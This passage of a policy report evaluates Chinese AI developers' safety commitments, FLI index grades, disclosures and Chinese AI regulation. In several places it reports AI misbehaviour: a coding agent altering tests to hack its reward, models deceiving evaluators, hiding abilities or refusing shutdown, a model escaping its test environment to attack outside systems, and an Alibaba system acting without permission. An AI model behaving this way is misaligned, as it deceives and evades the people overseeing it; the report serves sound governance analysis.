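In the November entry, FLI does not link to a framework or give a source, though for Anthropic and xAI it attributes the claim of substantial implementation to their survey responses. FLI may have relied on something Z.ai told it, or it may have counted a document that it later judged too limited. The July 2026 finding deserves more weight because it is more recent and Z.ai could refute it by pointing to a framework. Unless one is found, Z.ai has broken the Seoul promise that is easiest to check.

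### What the signatories reported in July 2025

Concordia AI dates the December signing to 24 December 2024 and says that CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were implementing the commitments. The request covered the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. CAICT wanted to compile best practices that other companies could follow.

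The results came out on a new website in July 2025. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing. CAICT presented the disclosures as 43 typical practices under the six commitments, covering safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The report does not name the 18 companies, but at least four of the 22 signatories apparently did not take part.

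If eighteen companies had each reported one practice for each of the six commitments, there would have been 108 entries. There were fewer, so either CAICT selected and merged the answers or many companies reported on only some of their promises. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and said they offered no detailed insight into individual companies. For example, a reader might learn that companies use red-teaming, but not whether Alibaba red-teamed a particular Qwen model before release.

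There is also no sign that anyone independently checked the answers. CAICT describes testing as a future way to ensure that disclosures are truthful and that the measures work, and it suggests regulatory sandboxes and cooperation with third parties. CAICT is also close to the companies, since it thanks the signatories Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in its report for their guidance and support. FLI relies on companies' statements too, but its grading sheets attribute them to particular companies, so an outsider can at least challenge an entry.

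CAICT's report uses Alibaba as its example of how a company sets basic safety limits, citing compliance points on personal information, content safety, model security and intellectual property. Its example of criteria for frontier risks is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts cyber, biological and other risks into levels and restricts deployment accordingly. CAICT had already collected the signatories' disclosures, so it may not have found a comparable Chinese example among them. This is only weak evidence, since OpenAI's framework is also better known, which could explain the choice.

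### Was there a second round?

The July follow-up led to a dispute about DeepSeek. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association presented the new China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The association is a network of institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers called the framework a "second round of commitments" and said that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from it. That would be worrying, because it would suggest that China's most famous AI developer had backed away from its promises after only seven months.

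According to a reply disputing the article, the document was only the AI Industry Alliance's plan for future work, so companies had nothing to sign yet, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments. If this is right, DeepSeek's absence would have no significance.

The text settles part of the dispute. It appears in Chinese and English in *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a repost of CAICT's announcement by the cybersecurity news site Secrss. The document consists of seven commitments and a preamble in which "we" promise to treat them as a code of conduct. It has no schedule and assigns no tasks, so it is not a work plan. The first five commitments are the same as in December 2024.

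But the "we" in the preamble refers to members of the association, and the text lists no companies. According to Concordia AI, the association's founding members were two universities, a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, three research laboratories and two government-affiliated think tanks. None is a commercial AI developer like DeepSeek or Alibaba. CAICT's president presented the document with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and another think tank. CAICT said it would next work with the "signatory companies" (签署企业) to put the document into practice. The announcement names no new signatories, so CAICT most likely meant the companies that had signed the December commitments.

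The July text therefore has no list of companies that DeepSeek could be missing from. CAICT's 2026 report supports this, as it gives 22 signatories for the December commitments and none for the July framework. Concordia AI also reported that the five new companies had joined the original 17, and it didn't mention DeepSeek leaving. AI Frontiers may have had other information about who took part, but its article doesn't cite any. On the available evidence, DeepSeek's absence from the July text should not count against it.

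The claim that DeepSeek disclosed its measures in July 2025 remains unconfirmed. CAICT's total of 18 out of 22 makes it plausible, but DeepSeek may not be among the 18. Even if it is, the disclosures contain too little detail about individual companies to show what DeepSeek did.

The July document also changed what companies might later have to do, by adding a seventh commitment on international cooperation and expanding the sixth to include assessing and preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings. The expanded sixth commitment is closer to Western safety frameworks, although it lists no specific dangers and adds no thresholds. At the same conference session, CAICT's president did warn of misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

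The revision may be a step back on loss of control. The December version's closest reference to the subject was a promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The July version omits that passage.

On 4 November 2026, CAICT and companies including Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba and ByteDance's Douyin launched a pledge on AI agents, separate from the 2024 commitments, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). Its eight measures cover matters such as making different companies' agents work together, but they also include monitoring agents and cutting them off if they behave abnormally, so that they don't exceed their authority or get out of control. This is closer to a promise to stop than anything in the December document, although it applies to agents already in use and not to the decision whether to release a model. The newspaper names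 only six of the 20 organisations behind the pledge, so its not mentioning DeepSeek or Z.ai is again no evidence that they didn't join.

### What a signature is worth

FLI's July 2026 grades for Safety Frameworks give a rough idea of how much its reviewers valued signatures. Four companies had no published framework:

| Company | Seoul commitments | December 2024 commitments | Safety Frameworks grade |
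|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | signed | signed | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not signed | signed | D- |
| DeepSeek | not signed | signed | F |
| Mistral | signed | not signed | F |

Signing a second set of commitments made no visible difference to Z.ai's grade, and Mistral got an F despite signing in Seoul. The letter grades may hide small differences in the scores. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a little more credit for having dedicated safety teams, which the first December commitment calls for, so the reviewers in effect rewarded them for visibly carrying out a promise.

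The record of voluntary commitments elsewhere supports this caution. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Those promises differ from the Seoul commitments, and a study of public disclosures can miss unpublished work. Still, a company's signature was clearly a poor guide to whether it could later show that it had kept its promises.

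Western companies have also complied unevenly with the Seoul commitments. All five in FLI's November 2025 indicator had signed the commitments and published a framework, but it was unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had put theirs into practice. For Anthropic and xAI, FLI relied on the companies' own accounts. Several leading American developers have since weakened their promises to pause, which resemble the part of the Seoul commitments that is hardest to keep.

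This makes it unfair to treat broken promises as a specifically Chinese problem. But Z.ai's record is still not equivalent to that of the five, because a company has to publish a framework before readers can examine it, criticise its thresholds and notice when the company weakens them.

Signing a pledge may mean something different in China. Singer points out that an earlier pledge from the AI Industry Alliance helped lay the foundations for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might take the December commitments seriously because it expects them to become law, or it might sign mainly to stay on good terms with the industry ministry, which oversees CAICT. It is impossible to tell from the signature which motive applies.

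Signatures are more useful for deciding which criteria a company can fairly reject. Z.ai promised thresholds and a published framework, so it cannot fairly object to being judged on them, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised either. They did promise safety teams, testing before release and public information about risks, so neither can reject those criteria as Western. FLI credits Alibaba Cloud with a dedicated safety team. Evidence that DeepSeek has kept these more modest promises would have to come from its own publications or from someone who has tested its work.

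## Looking for the evidence in Chinese

A Chinese developer could document its safety work in five main places: technical reports, policies and notices for users, filings with regulators, disclosures to the AI Industry Alliance, and answers to surveys. If Western graders gave low grades because they lacked evidence, some of the work they marked as absent should appear in these sources. Graders who read only English could miss part of it, but language is a smaller obstacle than the lack of detailed, public documents in Chinese. The most detailed documents are in English, and the Chinese ones are mostly very general or closed to the public.

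| Place | What the public can see | Language | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | The full text, with safety results if the company includes them | English | Scores on public benchmarks, by rerunning them on the open weights |
| Policies and user notices | General descriptions of safety measures | Chinese, sometimes also English | Very little, without dates or results |
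| Filings with regulators | None of the security assessments | Chinese | Nothing |
| Industry alliance disclosures | A list of general practices | Chinese | Nothing about a particular company |
| FLI's survey | Full answers from the companies that respond | English | Whether the answers fit the company's other statements and its conduct |

### Technical reports

Developers usually describe a new model in a technical report or a model card, a document on its abilities and limits. For its Summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted how many pages of these documents dealt with safety. DeepSeek's original report on R1 had 22 pages and nothing on safety evaluations. Z.ai's report on GLM-4 had about 12 pages, one of them on safety. Neither contained tests for help with biological or chemical weapons, cyber offence or AI research, or for scheming (a model covertly working against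 its overseers). Anthropic's document on Claude 4 had 122 pages, including 36 on frontier risks, but xAI had no model card for Grok 3. Both Chinese reports were in English, so FLI can't have missed a safety chapter because of the language.

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a fuller account of R1 in the journal *Nature*, this time with a safety evaluation. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025), DeepSeek became the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. It tested R1 and the V3 base model with both standard benchmarks and its own methods, and found that open-source models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks.

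An unofficial summary, *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, has more detail. DeepSeek ran six standard safety benchmarks and its own test set, which covers 28 types of problem in four areas. R1 did about as well as other frontier models on the general benchmarks but was weak on intellectual property. DeepSeek also described its risk controls, which combine a keyword filter with a model that reviews content. These controls don't come with the downloaded weights.

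This is the best example of missing evidence at any of the three companies. In July 2025 a grader could find no safety evaluation of R1, and two months later a detailed one was published. That evaluation may also explain part of DeepSeek's better grade for Risk Assessment in December 2025, when FLI was still assessing the same model. But the paper came out eight months after R1's release. DeepSeek may have run the tests before the release, or only later for the journal.

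The tests also cover only part of what FLI looks for. Standard safety benchmarks mostly measure how a model responds to harmful requests. They are less informative about how much help a determined user could get from it with a cyber attack or a biological weapon. Peer review adds an outside check that most safety reports lack, including Western ones, but it also has limits. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that the review clarified how DeepSeek trained its models but not how the models work through reasoning problems.

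DeepSeek doesn't seem to have continued the practice with its next flagship model, V4. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grading sheets list V4 as "Not Mentioned" in all five categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, autonomous AI research, scheming, and manipulation. DeepSeek already had safety tests and experience writing up the results, so a short safety section on V4 would have taken little work.

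Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max has the same five blanks. Yet FLI's reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for its "transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity", a model's tendency to act against its users' or developers' intentions. The two findings would be consistent if the disclosure concerned a different model or an incident. The reviewers mention a case in which an Alibaba system acted as an agent without permission, and they thought the company handled it properly. Such a disclosure could improve the grade for Current Harms without affecting Risk Assessment, which covers only the current flagship.

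Z.ai's GLM-5 is an intermediate case because the company says it ran final safety evaluations but gave no details. The evaluations may well have taken place, but outsiders cannot tell what they covered or how good they were.

### What DeepSeek tells its users

DeepSeek has also published a general statement in Chinese and English, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*. The journalist Vincent Chow notes in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that DeepSeek published the statement as Beijing was stepping up oversight of the industry.

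Much of the statement is about training data. DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe rights. It uses algorithms and human reviewers to find statistical biases. In a later stage of training, it adds specially constructed safety data to align the model with human values. It also puts warnings about false output on the welcome page, below generated text and at the bottom of the interface.

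On misuse, DeepSeek lists concerns about privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. Its stated countermeasures include "establishing internal risk management systems, conducting model safety assessments, performing red team testing". These are close to what it promised in December 2024, so the statement is some evidence that the company takes those promises seriously. But DeepSeek gives no results and doesn't say which models it tested or when, so a reader cannot tell whether it red-teamed V4 before release, or what the red team was looking for.

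At least one group of Western graders seems to have read the statement. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes what appears to be the statement's passage on public and licensed data, then gives DeepSeek zero on disclosure of how it acquires data. The company had said in broad terms where the data came from but little about how it obtained them, so the low score reflects the statement's vagueness rather than a failure to find it.

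### Filings that only regulators see

The filings are the most obvious place to look for safety work that outsiders never see. A company must submit a security assessment before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public. According to the Future of Life Institute, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service or have its app removed from stores. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all have strong reasons to do this work properly.

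But the filings probably contain little about frontier risks. FLI found no binding national regulation or standard that explicitly addresses those risks or sets out how to assess them. A company could submit everything the regulator asks for without testing whether its model helps people make weapons. Some companies may add such tests voluntarily, but there is no public sign of it. A filing is therefore good evidence that a company checks its model's output for prohibited content, but weak evidence that it does any other safety testing.

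The grades may already include some credit for this hidden work. FLI gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation with each domain, and says the ratings of all three companies largely reflect the regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". A reader who raises DeepSeek's grade because of its filings may be counting the same thing twice. CAICT published the industry alliance's disclosures with almost no detail about individual companies, so they don't help with grading either.

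### What Z.ai told FLI

FLI e-mailed its survey to all nine companies on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before the reviewers received the evidence. Sixteen of the 35 questions were about whistleblowing, and most of the others covered outside testing, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and plans. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply, although xAI had done so for every earlier edition.

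Z.ai's answers cover several things that graders could not have learned from its public documents:

| Subject | Z.ai's answer |
|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | It commissioned none |
| Safety framework | It has not published one yet |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI controllable | It has an internal plan but considers the field too uncertain to publish it |
| Technical safety team | A "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, working on immediate product safety |
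| Emergency response | It can return to an earlier model version worldwide within 12 hours, has held a live drill in the past year, and has a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster |
| Training a model to bring out dangerous abilities | It did this in at most two areas, and the one it named is deceptive alignment and autonomy |

The first two answers count against Z.ai because they show that the problem on both points is the company's practice. Without them, a defender could have argued that an outside tester had examined GLM-5 under a confidentiality agreement, or that Z.ai had a framework in Chinese. The answer on the framework also settles the contradiction between FLI's records of November 2025 and July 2026.

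Z.ai's Safety Center shows that the company has people working on safety full-time. When FLI asked companies to distinguish product safety from longer-term research, Z.ai mentioned only product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers that detect harmful content. More than ten people is a real team, but perhaps not one that could also run a broad programme of dangerous-capability evaluations.

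The emergency measures are more impressive. Z.ai selected all five that FLI listed, including a 24-hour line to the relevant government agencies, and FLI credited the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". FLI could not verify any of this. The measures also protect only people who use the model through Z.ai, not those who run a downloaded copy.

The last answer in the table is the most surprising, and it reveals frontier-risk work that Z.ai's public documents had not shown. Training a model to be good at a dangerous task is a demanding test, and especially relevant to open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can do the same. OpenAI did no such test for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private, but it did test its open-weight gpt-oss models in this way for biological and cyber risks. Z.ai tested in this way for autonomy and for deceptive alignment (a model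 that only appears to share its developers' goals). It did not select biology, chemistry or cyber offence, where the risk of misuse by downloaders is more direct.

The survey also makes it harder to excuse the companies that didn't reply. Z.ai answered it under the same national laws as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so Chinese law evidently doesn't stop a company from replying. Alibaba and DeepSeek may distrust an American campaign group or see no benefit in replying. The grades give them little reason to change their minds. FLI's sheet on outside testing records that Z.ai commissioned none and has "No public mention" for the other two, yet all three received an F in Risk Assessment.

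FLI's sheet nevertheless records a difference that the letter grades don't show. Z.ai did not commission outside testing of GLM-5, while it is unknown whether Alibaba and DeepSeek commissioned any for their models.

### New measures in 2026

FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the July grades don't reflect later changes. The most important of these came from Z.ai. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

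According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent the two weeks on a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then released the weights. It also published the model's scores on the cyber ability tests CyberGym and ExploitBench. FLI had dismissed GLM-5's CyberGym score as unrelated to risk assessment, but with GLM-5.3, Z.ai drew a conclusion about risk from the model's cyber abilities and changed its release plan. This is the main thing a safety framework is supposed to make a company do, though Z.ai had told FLI only months earlier that it hadn't published one.

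The use of outside partners is also a change from GLM-5. Two weeks is not unusually short, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told FLI that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester was two to three weeks.

However, Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had the results. This suggests it expected to release the weights regardless, and nobody outside the company knows whether a bad result would have made it wait longer. The delay may have given defenders a head start, but after the two weeks anyone could download GLM-5.3, including attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before they can use the models with the strongest cyber abilities.

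Z.ai was less open about a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. It first appeared under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. Users could try the model without knowing who had made it or whose safety documents to look for. Z.ai later confirmed that it had made the model, and released the weights.

Z.ai's warning that its model was dangerously capable also advertised the model. The company said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). But Z.ai could have advertised the score and released the weights on the same day, so the delay still counts as a safety measure.

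Less is public about the other measures. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in late October 2026 that Moonshot had restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. How much this helps depends on whether Moonshot trained the models to refuse or only put filters on its own service, since those filters don't apply to downloaded copies. Outsiders can at least test whether Kimi refuses requests for help with an attack.

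Two weeks earlier, the same newsletter had covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking by AI agents. A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well in training without doing the task properly. A coding agent, for example, might alter the tests that check its code. This work is relevant to loss of control, because a model that learns to cheat in training may also learn to get around human oversight. It could count as technical safety research under FLI's Existential Safety domain, where DeepSeek had an F in July. But DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to do it, since customers don't want agents that cheat, and it is not evidence that DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

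ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety may be less of a commitment to safety than its name suggests. TechNode, citing the Chinese news site IT Home, reports that it has the same rank in the company as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the AI unit Seed. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But the department reportedly grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, and the work TechNode describes is finding, generating and cleaning training data and checking its quality. None of this is testing for frontier risks. If the department's Chinese name uses *anquan*, "data and security" may be the better translation. A grader should wait for evidence of what the department does before giving ByteDance credit for a safety team.

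### Tests that nobody published

The strongest claim that DeepSeek does more safety testing than it discloses comes from a single anonymous source. In *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, Chow (2025) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the company had tested its models' ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyber attacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results or respond to Chow's request for comment, and it was unclear which models it had tested or when.

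The claim is plausible. DeepSeek says in its public statement that it carries out safety assessments and red-teaming, and in December 2025 FLI noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks. A company able to build R1 could certainly run such tests. However, Chow's article appeared while Beijing was promoting awareness of frontier risks, so someone close to DeepSeek had a motive to present the company as responsible. Even if the source was right, it doesn't follow that DeepSeek tests every flagship, that it tests before release or that it tries hard to bring out dangerous abilities. The claim also covers only two capabilities, and neither involves biological or chemical weapons.

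How much DeepSeek's silence counts against it depends on how often companies that run such tests publish the results. Suppose a grader starts with an even chance that a company tests for dangerous capabilities, then finds no published results. If 80% of the companies that test also publish, the chance that this one tests falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If only 10% publish, it barely changes:

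(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

The percentages are invented, but the difference matters when reading the grades. According to Chow, Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published their frontier risk evaluations, while Chinese companies did not announce such details. The lack of published evaluations was therefore weaker evidence against DeepSeek than it would have been against Anthropic. It becomes stronger evidence as more Chinese companies publish, and Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is a step toward wider publication.

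The counter-argument is that unpublished tests cannot reassure outsiders, who need to know which model the company tested, how hard the testers tried, what they found and whether the result could have stopped the release. Without that information, they cannot tell a careful evaluation from an afternoon of casual prompting. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still say truthfully that it had run the tests.

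This is a good reason not to give DeepSeek a higher grade based on the anonymous claim. It doesn't show that the tests were worthless or that they never took place. A private test can prevent harm if it leads the company to fix or delay a model. But secrecy is a bigger problem for open-weight models, because the people who download them take over decisions about safeguards that the developer would otherwise make, and they need the test results to make those decisions well.

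Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. For example, a full account of a successful cyber test could help attackers. OpenAI told FLI that some outside testers, including government bodies, prefer not to make their full findings public, but OpenAI still names the testers and the risks they examined. DeepSeek could do the same for V4 in a few paragraphs, in Chinese or English.

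Until it does, the fairest description of DeepSeek's work on cyber offence and self-replication is "not shown". A grader would need an admission like Z.ai's to conclude that DeepSeek had not done the work. No one has claimed, even anonymously, that DeepSeek has tested for biological or chemical risks.

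## Testing the charge that the criteria are Western-centric

A defender of DeepSeek could answer that publishing test results is an American habit and that a Chinese company should give its evidence to the regulator. The Future of Life Institute raised much the same objection to its own index when it gave Z.ai and DeepSeek an F in the summer of 2025. It said that norms such as self-governance were "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It also pointed out that China already regulated advanced AI and so relied less on companies to govern themselves, whereas the United States and Britain had passed no comparable law.

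The strongest version of the charge is that an index could reward the weaker safeguard if it gives points for published promises and few or none for submitting to a regulator's control. An American company's safety framework is largely a promise that the company can rewrite, and several companies have weakened theirs. A Chinese company answers to a regulator that can keep its product off the market. In 2023, Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) finished its rules on generative AI, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

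FLI's caveat is the clearest statement of the charge, but others have made related arguments. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of impressions from the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo writes that foreign observers kept asking where China's AI safety institute was. He writes that this may have been the wrong question because China spreads the work over a network of organisations. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

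The criteria could be Western-centric in the form of evidence they call for (a public plan or a confidential filing) or in the risks they cover (biological weapons or prohibited content). The charge is much better supported for the form of evidence than for the choice of risks.

### What Chinese rules require

The table combines the notes on Chinese law in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index with Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of China's AI rules in 2025.

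| Rule | What a company has to do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | File the service and complete a security assessment before launch | Binding |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Follow a set method for the assessment | Recommended, but regulators use it to judge compliance |
| Labelling measures (in force since September 2025) | Put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata | Binding |
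| Incident reporting measures (September 2025) | Report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours | Binding |
| Emergency response guide for generative AI (September 2025) | Sort incidents into four levels and report serious ones immediately | Guidance |

GB/T 45654-2025 shows why voluntary and binding requirements are hard to separate in China. The standard carries no penalties of its own, but companies use its method for the compulsory assessment, so a company that falls short of the standard can fail the assessment. A company that breaks the underlying rules can face fines, suspension, loss of its licence, lawsuits from users and, in serious cases, criminal charges.

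Regulators do enforce these rules. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI, which began by targeting unregistered models. By June, platforms in Shanghai alone had removed more than 820,000 items and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline, according to Mondaq.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese regulation requires. The institute wrote that content labelling and incident reporting gave these companies a stronger baseline than their Western counterparts on some indicators. Watermarking is one of the index's indicators, and the EU and California have passed labelling requirements similar to China's, so Chinese law and Western criteria are nearly the same on labelling.

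The contrast between voluntary American commitments and Chinese law has faded since FLI wrote its caveat. The July 2026 grading sheets cite laws in California, New York and Illinois, some not yet in force. Under these laws, large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. Publication is therefore becoming a legal duty for the American companies in the index. This weakens the claim that the index rewards voluntary habits, but a critic could reply that it now measures Chinese companies against American state law.

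### Frontier risks in Chinese rules

The charge is weaker on the risks themselves, since FLI found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks. The local rules in its July 2026 notes do little to fill the gap. A Shenzhen regulation requires an assessment of high-risk AI applications before use but doesn't specify the risks, and it doesn't apply to Z.ai in Beijing or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its section on what to evaluate covers only cyber risks.

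National guidance goes much further than the binding rules. TC260, the committee that writes China's technical standards on cybersecurity and AI safety, has published three editions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is government guidance for the whole country rather than a company's safety framework. According to The Standard, the first edition, from September 2024, included the possibility that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

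etnet's *【ＡＩ】《人工智能安全治理框架》2.0版發布* (2025) reported that the second edition was released on 15 September 2025 as a TC260 technical document. It added the prevention of loss of control as a principle. According to FLI's notes, it also warns about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and calls for developers to test regularly whether their models could escape control. FLI's reviewers look for something similar under Risk Assessment, so a developer that ran no such tests would be ignoring Chinese guidance as well as Western expectations.

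TC260 published the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, three months after FLI stopped collecting evidence. The new edition describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse to shut down, and AI agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It also mentions a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked real outside systems to improve its score. The introduction warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that people may not be able to predict or control.

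The main danger of open-weight models is central to the Chinese grades, and Chinese guidance recognises it even though most of China's leading developers release such models. TC260 notes that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders have trouble auditing their safeguards.

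The new edition still doesn't fill the gap that FLI identified, because it is guidance. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes its purpose as building consensus and improving the ability to prevent and respond to risks. The framework has five risk levels, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary. TC260 bases the grading on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. In their frameworks, Western companies more typically assess how much a model helps with a particular weapon or attack.

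A May 2026 policy on AI agents comes closer to a rule on frontier risks. In it, the CAC, the industry ministry and the state economic planner named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. FLI's statement may therefore have been slightly too broad by July, depending on how binding the policy is. However, the policy concerns agents in operation, and The Standard's report on it doesn't mention testing a model for help with biological weapons before release.

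By September 2026, China had also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse said would be the first of its kind in the world. If regulators adopt it, the standard will cover at least part of the loss-of-control problem, and FLI will have to revise its notes.

### What the notes on Chinese law changed

FLI responded to the charge by adding notes on Chinese regulation to each domain of its grading sheets, starting with the December 2025 edition, so that reviewers would read Chinese evidence in its regulatory setting instead of applying American and European assumptions. The grades for Z.ai and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies FLI had graded before the change, rose and then fell.

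| Domain | Z.ai: July 2025, December 2025, July 2026 | DeepSeek: July 2025, December 2025, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F, D+, F | F, D, F |
| Current Harms | D, D, C- | D, D+, D- |
| Safety Frameworks | F, D-, D- | F, F, F |
| Existential Safety | F, F, F | F, F, F |
| Governance & Accountability | D+, D, F | D+, D, F |
| Information Sharing | D, C-, D | F, C-, D- |
| **Overall score** | **0.62, 1.12, 0.88** | **0.37, 1.02, 0.47** |

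The effect of the notes can be estimated by using the Western companies as a comparison group. Between July and December 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek gained an average of 0.58 points, while the five Western companies gained an average of 0.11. The difference of about 0.47 points, nearly half a letter grade, therefore seems to come from something specific to the Chinese companies.

Besides the notes, FLI changed its panel, indicators and benchmarks for the December edition, and both Chinese companies had disclosed more about their work. The 0.47 points reflect all of these changes, and two Chinese companies are too few to separate their effects.

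The domain grades also don't match what one would expect if FLI's July 2026 notes had led reviewers to give credit for Chinese law. Z.ai's grade rose most in Risk Assessment, where the notes list no applicable national rules, and both companies' grades fell in Governance & Accountability despite the notes. New disclosures seem a better explanation for the rise in Risk Assessment, though the guidance in the notes may have made reviewers more generous.

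FLI kept the notes in July 2026, but much of the gain disappeared. Over the whole year, Z.ai gained 0.26 points, the same as Meta and almost the same as Google DeepMind. DeepSeek gained only 0.10. So if the notes added several tenths of a point, something else largely cancelled that out. The new flagship models came with little or no published risk assessment, which probably explains much of the decline. FLI had also changed the panel again (two reviewers left and one joined), added two indicators and given reviewers the summaries of American state law.

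FLI could run a direct test by giving two groups of reviewers the same evidence, with notes for only one group, and comparing their grades. If it also published individual grades, outsiders could see whether the reviewers who joined in December graded more generously than the others.

Even well-written notes can only change how reviewers interpret the evidence. FLI's indicators still include the EU's code of practice and the G7's reporting process, but not the December 2024 commitments, which all three Chinese companies signed. In December 2025, FLI advised all three to consider signing the EU code. It dropped that advice from its main recommendations in July 2026 but kept the indicator. The choice of indicators is biased, but the effect is small. With even weights, full marks on both the EU and G7 indicators would add at most 0.14 points to an overall score.

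The notes also need more care. The July 2026 version still refers to DeepSeek's R1, although FLI was grading V4, which suggests that FLI reused some text from the previous edition. FLI also tells reviewers that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments, which are common in America, or government drafts that have not taken effect, which are common in China. This describes the problem fairly, but it leaves each reviewer to decide how much weight to give a Chinese draft.

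### Replies to the charge

FLI calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one", since one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed in July 2026. The American company, xAI, is the most relevant here because it publishes in English and works under the same laws as Anthropic. It scored 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so the criteria don't place every American company above every Chinese one.

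The criteria could still lower a Chinese company's score by a few tenths of a point. xAI may have been bad enough to fall below two companies that FLI had marked too harshly. Mistral's F supports FLI's case even less, because Mistral, like the Chinese companies, works under binding regulation and releases open-weight models. The five American companies averaged 1.78, the three Chinese companies 0.74, and Mistral scored 0.33. A critic could read these scores as evidence of a bias towards American practice that hurts Europeans too. The averages cannot show whether such a bias exists, since companies in different regions may also differ in how much safety work they do.

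Chinese officials' statements about frontier risks are better evidence. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems, according to The Standard. Two weeks later a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). After Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me", Triolo reports.

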